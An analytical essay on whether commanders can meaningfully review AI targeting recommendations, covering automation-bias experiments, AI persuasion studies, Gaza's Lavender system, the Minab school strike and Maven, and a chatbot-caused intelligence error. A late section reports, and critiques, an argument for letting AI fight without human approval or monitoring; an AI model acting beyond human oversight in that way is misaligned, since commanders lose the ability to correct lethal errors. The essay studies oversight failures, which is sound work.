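The detection rates in the example are invented, and the published experiments don't provide real ones for a targeting cell. The experiments measure automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

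*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment, which dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the plane. After answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst on their team, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

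People who knew the least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

The curve shows how much people relied on the advice, but not how often it misled them, because the count includes changes from wrong answers to right ones. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds. That is barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to advice from a human or a machine.

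In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 future officers, all cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could have seen the right answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

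Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in technology and decision making may explain the gap, but they don't claim to have proved it. Other explanations are possible. The cadets answered three years later, when AI was far more familiar. They were also better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, and the statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. None of them had held a command or worked a night shift in a headquarters.

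The experiment shows how often bad advice led cadets to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so the 8% doesn't imply that they detected 92% of bad recommendations. A cadet who had already misidentified the plane and then received advice that agreed with the mistake had no reason to change the answer. The experiment also doesn't show how many bad recommendations cadets would have caught if the recommendations had come first.

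Research on serving officers mostly concerns their opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. In a conjoint experiment, the officers judged descriptions of imaginary systems whose features varied at random, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature mattered. Their trust in AI for strategic deliberation depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. His article *Trust but verify* (2024) reports that service members generally doubted the merits of partnering with AI in a war against a near-equal enemy.

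These answers suggest that officers are not naive about machines. But an officer can express distrust of AI in a questionnaire and still approve the ninetieth recommendation of the night without opening the image. Lushenko's respondents had no errors to find, and the cadets worked only with aircraft silhouettes. None of these studies gave commanders a stream of plans written by a language model, with a known number of faults, and counted how many of the faults they caught. That experiment would be the most informative for the colonel.

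### Whether a person improves on the software

Civilian research includes many more experiments, but its results are less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23).

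Combining people with AI lowered performance where the AI was the stronger of the two. In one set of experiments, people who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, four points below the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

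In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, as the colonel does when software recommends a target. Developers often add confidence scores and explanations to help reviewers, but on average these made no significant difference.

Most of that AI was older than current language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers, and find much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work, but the agreement with the earlier manual analysis makes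 a major error less likely.

If the best program in the Air Force's third experiment plans more reliably than a hurried crew, these results predict that giving the crew the final decision would lower the program's score. That isn't enough reason to remove the reviewers. The experiments measured the AI on tasks with known answers, whereas a headquarters learns how accurate its software is against a new enemy only after using it for some time. Average accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, though a strike on a school is worse than a missed supply truck. A sounder conclusion is that reviewers add most when they have information the software lacks. For example, a battalion commander who drove past a barn yesterday can improve on the image-recognition model's assessment of it, but an exhausted captain looking at the same picture as the model probably can't.

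Dividing the work may help more than having one party check the other. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI together did better when they handled separate parts of a task. The researchers warn that this is a correlation across very different experiments, and only three experiments in their earlier analysis had assigned the parts in advance.

### How errors get past a reviewer

Automation bias is a convenient name for several problems, and giving reviewers more time solves only some of them.

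Deference means accepting advice because of its source. In the nine-country experiment, people gave more weight to an AI algorithm than to a human analyst when the researchers described both as still in testing, but more weight to the analyst when both were described as well tested. The cadets treated the AI and the analyst much alike, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration, and it would be in a headquarters with honest test reports. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A reviewer who relies on such a description depends on the office that wrote it to be accurate.

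Deference can also be reasonable. A reviewer with 4.8 minutes and no second source may have no better basis for a decision than the software's record. According to a commentary from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, systems that reduce people's mental load also encourage them to hand over judgement. Militaries buy these systems to reduce that load, so the two effects are hard to separate.

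Attention fades when errors are rare. In the invented example, each reviewer sees 125 recommendations in a ten-hour shift, and about six are wrong, or one every hour and a half. If better software cut the error rate to 1%, a reviewer would meet roughly one error in eight hours. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate assistance than with assistance of varying accuracy. Suppose the better software also lowered the reviewers' detection rate from 30% to 10%. The eight reviewers would then miss nine errors in total, down from 35, so the division would be safer overall. But they would have spent 80 hours catching one error, and the division would have very little protection if the software started to fail.

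Anchoring means that the first option people see influences their later judgements. A colonel who sees a plan to cross the ford at three in the morning will tend to ask whether three is too early or whether the ford needs another company. She is less likely to ask whether to cross there at all. The aircraft experiments provide little evidence about this because every participant had to answer before seeing any advice, which probably protected them from anchoring. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently. A headquarters could have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, but forming that judgement takes most of the 15 minutes of a proper review.

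Some errors never reach the reviewer. The War on the Rocks article describes a "triage trap", in which AI quietly determines the options that a commander sees. If the software never lists a second launcher in the woods, a reviewer with an hour per recommendation will miss it, just as one with a minute would. The West Point experiment couldn't measure these errors of omission because participants always had a plane in front of them. A staff can find them only by looking beyond the list, at sources such as raw drone footage or a report from a patrol.

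Selection is unavoidable, though, because human analysts can examine at most 4% of the intelligence, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by The Decoder. A staff without AI also leaves nearly all of it unseen, but the colonel can at least ask her intelligence officer what he skipped.

### When the software argues for its plan

A language model can explain why it recommends a target and answer objections, so the reviewer has to judge an argument as well as a picture. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in their earlier analysis. The larger gains may not mean that people checked the advice better. If advice is usually right, a more convincing explanation will raise the average score even if it also makes wrong advice harder to reject.

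*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, reports four experiments on how convincing the models can be, with almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

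The debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but their results didn't improve significantly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

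Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage to the number of factual claims, about 37 per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

This finding carries over only partly to a headquarters. The participants were members of the public discussing politics with strangers, and nothing depended on their answers. An officer can consult maps, other sources and a staff, and is accountable for the result. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about an issue, although it remained above five points. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, which a sensible designer of planning software wouldn't do.

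That last difference is smaller than it looks, because the instruction was to persuade by providing information, and a planning tool also provides information. A reviewer with 4.8 minutes can read 300 words of fluent justification, but she can't check a dozen factual claims in it. Probasco and colleagues have a related worry that conversational interfaces encourage operators to treat the system as a human companion and use it for tasks nobody has tested it on.

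The AI's effect on opinions mostly faded over five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections but doesn't help the colonel, who decides within minutes of reading the argument. The slowed-down AI may be more relevant to her. A headquarters could limit a program's justification to what a staff officer would write and require a source for each claim, so that its reviewers have something short enough to check.

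### Patriot and Aegis

Air defence crews have worked with automated recommendations for decades, so there is evidence from outside the laboratory. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 within two weeks, killing three airmen. The Patriot system tracks and classifies airborne objects, and in automatic mode it can engage them unless the crew intervenes. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Crews relied on the automatic settings by default, which made such a chain more likely.

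Aegis, the Navy's shipboard counterpart, can also engage automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for CSET by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), compares the two systems. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently depending on their protocols, doctrine, training and certification, and that choices in any of these areas can build automation bias into the way people work. The experiments above test individuals, so they may miss this effect. A cadet who resists bad advice in a survey may later join a unit whose standing procedure is to leave the system in automatic mode. CSET's summary adds that organisations can succeed in reducing the bias, but accidents remain possible.

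Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead blames such accidents on the way armed forces buy and develop software. One of his examples is an earlier Patriot failure, in the 1991 Gulf War, when the system lost precision in tracking incoming missiles after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they didn't hurry it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Crews could not have detected the drift by watching the console more closely, so the warning had to come from engineers who knew how crews used the system in the field.

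Both explanations can be true, and together they suggest that a headquarters shouldn't expect its reviewers to catch every kind of fault. Reviewers may notice that a supposed launcher is a grain truck, but faults in the software itself are more likely to show up in testing, or when someone compares many recommendations with what turned out to be there.

The comparison with target review is loose because the timing differs. An air defence crew judges one object at a time, often in seconds, and usually learns soon afterwards what it hit. Target reviewers may have minutes or days to decide, but can wait much longer to find out what was hit.

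### Good advice that people refuse

The standard example of the opposite mistake also involves Aegis. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. Ding counts the case as a software failure, so he places less blame on the crew. In both accounts, the system had the correct information, but this did not prevent the attack.

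Algorithm aversion is the refusal of good machine advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. The figure is probably much too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520 trials, and the published count is 516. That count therefore seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, including those in which cadets kept an answer the AI had confirmed, which isn't aversion.

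There is better evidence that unaided people also make many mistakes. In the Air Force's third experiment, more than half of the human crews' plans were not viable. In Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians after analysts misread what they were watching. The Economist judges the American and Israeli targeting systems far better than their predecessors at locating targets and limiting civilian casualties per strike, although it also reports the mistaken attack on a girls' school in Minab. Fewer casualties per strike can still mean more deaths overall if the number of strikes grows enough.

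An assessment of the review should also count the sound recommendations that reviewers refuse. Suppose that the eight reviewers, at 4.8 minutes per recommendation, refuse 10% of the sound ones. They would stop 15 wrong recommendations and 95 sound ones. The colonel could accept that ratio for strikes on supply trucks, since a truck that escapes today may well be listed again tomorrow. But she could lose a company if reviewers mistakenly refuse a recommendation to move it out of a launcher's range.

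## What happened when commanders used AI targeting in Gaza and Iran?

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran both used AI to build long target lists, and both kept people in the approval process. Neither country has published records of its reviews, and most of what is known about them comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. This evidence is less certain than results from an experiment with a known number of errors, but it involves real targets and time pressure.

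### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used at least two programs to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommended buildings, and Lavender picked out people. Before the war, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet that intelligence officers used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a new machine found 100 in a day during the fighting of 2021.

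The most detailed account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published that April by +972 Magazine and Local Call and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the program learned the habits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for similar patterns in the rest of the population, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Changing phones often or belonging to a messaging group with a known militant could raise a person's score. Lavender's list held as many as 37,000 names in the first weeks of the war.

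About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about membership in 90% of cases. Commanders then let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw data behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

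Checking that a target is male catches women marked by mistake, but very few other errors. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that once belonged to one. Any man among them would pass the check. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. With a sample of 400, sampling error alone would put the number anywhere from 2,600 to 4,800. The military did not attack everyone on the list, and no published figure shows how many of the wrongly marked people it killed.

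The 20-second reviews look like a choice about priorities rather than a result of the list's length. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. A hundred analysts could have given every name 15 minutes in twelve eight-hour days. Analysts who read Arabic and had the right clearances were presumably scarce, and officers wanted to strike while they knew the targets' locations. But the army had called up hundreds of thousands of reservists and could probably have spent more than 20 seconds on each name.

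In this account, the commanders' most important decision was to accept the sample. They approved the method once, and the officers below them mostly confirmed its output from then on. This is close to supervising by exception, but nobody seems to have set up a way to send doubtful cases back for a proper review. A sample is a reasonable way to test a program, but the test needs repeating whenever the military changes the cut-off score or the people it is looking for change their habits.

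### How good the evidence from Gaza is

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It told the Guardian, which published its own account from the same interviews, that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements.

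The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a talk that the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. The Guardian reported on a recording of the talk in April 2024. He described a tool that ranked people by their resemblance to known members of a group, and said the military had used it in 2021 to find Hamas squad commanders. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The second part of the denial may accurately describe the rules, but officers could still spend only 20 seconds on the independent examination the rules require, particularly if their superiors have told them the list is reliable.

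Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. In December 2024 the New York Times, drawing on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on ordinary fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians. Abraham's sources had given a limit of 15 to 20. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May, when the Gaza health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The figures, which the military disputed, suggest that a very high share of the dead were civilians, but they can't show how many died because of a wrong name on a list.

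The 20-second and 10% figures have much weaker support. Both come from a handful of anonymous officers, and nobody outside the military has seen the sample. Even less is public about how reviewers checked the buildings that the Gospel recommended.

Much of the harm would have occurred even if the target list had contained no errors. Commanders decided how many civilian deaths they would accept for each fighter targeted, and officers told Abraham that the military often bombed low-ranking men at home with their families because that was the easiest place to find them. The officers said that before the war the military had reserved such strikes for senior figures, whom analysts vetted one at a time. Lavender made it practical to extend the strikes to low-ranking men by listing thousands of them, but commanders chose to adopt that policy.

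### Iran: over a thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours while using the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets struck within weeks, according to reporting by The Atlantic cited in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

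Accounts differ on how much of the list came from software. Maven at the time included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, down to the direction of attack and the munitions. But a letter of 24 July on a U.S. Senate (2026) website refers to "preselected lists of targets", and many of the places on them had been in American databases for years. "Suggested" may therefore mean that the software pulled known sites from a database and ranked them, rather than discovered them.

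Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions is consistent with everything published about the campaign. Reporting on the best-documented error describes several layers of human review.

### How a school stayed on the list

On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths there and at an adjacent pharmacy, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. An American official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault within two weeks of the attack. But by June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the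 Iranian armed forces.

The fullest reconstruction comes from Bloomberg, whose findings appear in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Together with CNN's and the Washington Post's reporting, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. **The site changes.** In 2013 the school building stood inside the military compound. By 2016 it had a fence and its own entrance, according to satellite images described in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, as the Washington Post found in an analysis that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried.
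2. **An analyst notices.** In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a digital tool with no connection to the main targeting database. That database still listed the building as a military facility.
3. **Planners prepare for war.** Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, and the staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. Analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites came last.
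4. **The record enters Maven.** The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, supplied the outdated information, and US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, created the strike coordinates from it, according to the CNN report in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Maven combined information on the targets and helped to prioritise them.
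5. **People review the target.** Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders all handled it. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team looked at it.

The reviewers seem to have relied on a single database entry, much like two analysts who confirm a launcher from the same drone frame. A lawyer who is wrongly told that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guards can still consider whether the strike is proportionate, but her assessment will rest on that error.

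The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. Its age explains less than it seems to, because pictures from 2019 should already have shown the fence, the entrance and the play area. Someone may have looked at the pictures and seen what the label led him to expect, since there was a base next door. The reviewers may also have seen only a summary, as no published account establishes what was on their screens.

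### AI, haste, staff cuts and bad records

The error began in the records, before Maven was used in the war. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder. The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA misidentified the building. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such an error still listed the embassy at its old address.

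*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, the targeting platform carried alerts that some Iranian records needed rechecking, and senior commanders set those alerts aside to save time. "It was obviously old info," one source said. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this account.

CNN's account seems to conflict with Bloomberg's finding of high confidence at every stage, but both can be right if the alerts gave only the age of a record. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old, so there must have been many alerts. A warning on much of the list doesn't help a reviewer find the one wrong entry, and commanders who had to attack within days could easily come to treat it as routine. They could still have held back the flagged targets that nobody had time to check,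 since a naval building that had stood in the same place for a decade would probably still be there later.

Analysts had a sound military reason to update the records on launchers before those on buildings, because launchers move. This order reduces the risk of missing a target, but it does little to protect civilians, because a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same.

Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target in an optional procedure called target vetting. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

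Staff cuts removed people whose job was to look for civilians. Pete Hegseth's department had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a handful of the posts. Across the armed forces, about 200 people had once worked on preventing and assessing civilian harm, and former staff told ProPublica that roughly 90% of the mission was gone. If the approvals took four days and each team member worked ten hours a day, ten people could have spent 24 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could have spent only 2.4 minutes. A full team might not have identified the school, but its members would have started by asking who used the building, and the playground was visible from above.

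Anonymous officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the school strike, according to Gizmodo. Former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Nothing published since shows that a model misread an image of the school or invented its military use. But the early statements came within three weeks of the strike, when investigators did not yet fully understand how the bad information had travelled.

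Bloomberg later found a less direct contribution. Some military personnel had expected Maven to flag inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be right about what it had agreed to supply, but if some officers believe the software checks the records while Palantir believes the officers do, the records can go unchecked without either noticing. This differs from ordinary automation bias because the officers were relying on a check that the program had never made.

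AI also contributed to the pace of targeting, since a staff that can process 1,000 targets in days is more likely to be ordered to do so. But on the available evidence, the software mattered much less than the uncorrected record and the decision to go ahead despite the alerts. If Central Command had used the same database without Maven, the school would probably still have been on the list. A smaller staff working by hand might not have reached it on the first day, but that delay would not be a reliable safeguard.

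One strike also can't show whether Maven made the whole campaign more or less accurate. That would take a count of mistaken strikes among the 13,000 and a comparable count for a campaign without Maven. Airwars attempted something closer to this for an earlier war in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which examined the first American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased and that there was no evidence the technology had reduced it. The increase could have had other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules.

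### The inquiry

Military investigators seem to have learned the basic facts quickly. After a major strike, American analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it did. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Analysts completed the first two stages within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

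An American official told him that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. Cohen's sources disagreed and said both could have gone ahead at once. They thought leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's analysis of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claims about them and its director later lost his job.

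The general submitted his findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, two dozen Democratic senators asked for the complete, unredacted findings in a letter published on a Senate website (U.S. Senate, 2026). The official who spoke to Cohen attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. Also in July, Trump said that old intelligence or a mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

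In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) covered the news the same day, and *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) added that the report had been almost finished for months. On 22 November, 72news.ru still described the causes as undisclosed.

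The secrecy matters for targeting as well as for accountability. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) demanded accountability in March, arguing that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers have access to the interviews with those involved in the strike, while other commanders were still attacking Iran. A commander who supervises a targeting system has to learn which errors it misses. If headquarters keeps its best-documented error from the people approving the next day's strikes, they can only keep trusting the records as before.

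### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir applied some lessons in dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting of September 2026. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added more publicly available information to the process and tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

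These repairs are sensible for a case like Minab. Public maps and ordinary satellite pictures come from outside the military database, so reviewers can use them to find errors in it. A flag reading "this building has a playground" is far more useful than one reading "this record is old", because the reviewer then knows what to check.

Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the building from that day's list, the building can still reappear in the next plan, or at another headquarters that doesn't use the new function, unless someone also changes the original entry. The analyst in 2019 had the same problem when the note stayed in a separate tool.

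Bloomberg's account, as relayed, does not include a test of how many stale or mistaken records the new function finds. Officers at Central Command would need that figure, because some of them assumed Maven could find such records before it could. Now that it can, they have better grounds to rely on it and perhaps less reason to check the records themselves. A simple trial would place known civilian buildings among old military entries, then count how many the software flags and how many of those flags reviewers act on. The second count may matter more, because commanders set aside the last set of warnings. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated or incorrect intelligence could lead to deadly errors.

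### The Chinese ship

In another incident from the same war, officials found the mistake in time. In the spring of 2026, American forces had aircraft in the air and were preparing to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Four anonymous sources told CNN that the report was wrong.

The error began when a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst accepted the answer, used AI again to put it into the standard format and sent it up the chain of command. It's unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

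Officials found the mistake when they rechecked the analyst's report shortly before the operation. They realized that AI had produced its contents, checked the chatbot's conclusion about the cargo, and called off the boarding, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN's sources did not name these officials or explain why they rechecked the report. The published accounts do not mention a software alert or standard check, and the sources said the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in this kind of work.

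Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, so the story depends on CNN's four sources. If they are right, the commanders who began the operation could not see that the report differed from any other, because a human analyst had signed it and it had the usual layout. Labels on the AI-written passages, with a link to the intelligence behind each claim, would have let them question the report hours earlier.

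The officials had advantages that the Minab reviewers lacked. They had only one ship to assess, the danger of a clash with China gave them a strong reason to be careful, and the preparations left time to check again. They could also trace the claim back to its source. At Minab, the correct information was in a tool that the targeting staff did not see, and the school was one entry among more than a thousand. The ship case is weak evidence that human review works, because the sources said that comparable errors had happened before and nobody has published how many the military caught.

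## Which decisions can commanders leave to AI, and which not?

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship could wait, because a clash with China would have been far worse than a delay. A missile crew can't wait when a warhead is half a minute away. Most writers on military AI accept both cases, but they disagree about how many of a commander's decisions resemble each one and how much improvements in software will change that.

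### The case for removing the human pause

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes an unusually bold case for delegation in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He expects AI to have full control of the opening battles of a major war after 2030. He also expects any armed force that requires people to approve AI decisions, or even to monitor them and step in when needed, to lose. In his scenario, thousands of drone swarms attack at once while software agents fight over networks and satellites and redirect the surviving drones from second to second. A side that pauses for an officer to check a decision acts on outdated information, while its opponent keeps going. Lacey assumes artificial general intelligence, AI that performs every mental task at least as well as people do, although he thinks software trained specifically for war would be enough.

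His argument works only if speed decides the outcome, the enemy is just as fast, and quick mistakes are cheap.

Speed decides some contests, such as a missile against an interceptor, but it matters less where soldiers and vehicles have to move. The software in the Air Force's third experiment saved roughly 18 minutes per plan, which is less than 1% of the colonel's 48 hours, and her battalions would still need most of a night to reach the ford. If the enemy wrecked her plan ten times, the software would save her about three hours. Lacey writes that Maven made American targeting five times as fast and that adding Claude made it another ten times faster. Even if those figures are right, the loser of such a strike campaign may refuse to accept defeat, and both sides may run out of drones and missiles first, as Lacey concedes. Soldiers would then have to take and hold ground, which they can't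 do at machine speed.

There is little evidence of an equally fast enemy. Lacey mentions a Chinese announcement that one soldier can control 200 drones, which followed an American figure of 110, but neither number comes from a battle. In Iran, the United States chose when to attack, so the rush to approve 1,000 targets came from its own timetable. A commander can train her headquarters to work in a fast, automated mode and use it only against an enemy who requires it. Two armies that followed Lacey's advice would gain no advantage over each other, and both would be exposed to their software's errors.

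A swarm of 10,000 drones can waste 1,000 of them on a decoy and carry on, but a mistaken strike on a school does far more serious harm. The War on the Rocks article adds that restraint holds alliances together and sustains support for a war at home, so democracies that give up oversight for speed also give up a source of strength. That is a good argument for oversight in a long campaign with allies, but it is less persuasive for a force that could lose its air defences in the first ten minutes.

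Lacey keeps the commander, but his AI follows a commander's intent that probably runs to tens of thousands of pages. Officers have to write every moral limit into it because the software will have none of its own. The colonel's intent was three sentences long, and her captains could fill the gaps with training and common sense, whereas Lacey's officers would have to foresee them.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, gives reasons to doubt that they could. It revisits the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel on software for President Reagan's proposed missile shield. Parnas pointed out that the software relied on assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable through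 repairs in the field. Programmers flew out to ships by helicopter, and crews in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of their computer trucks. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Today's learning software handles unfamiliar inputs better than the hand-written rules of the 1980s did, and Lacey expects it to reprogram itself as it fights. But officers still cannot rehearse the first day of a war against the real enemy.

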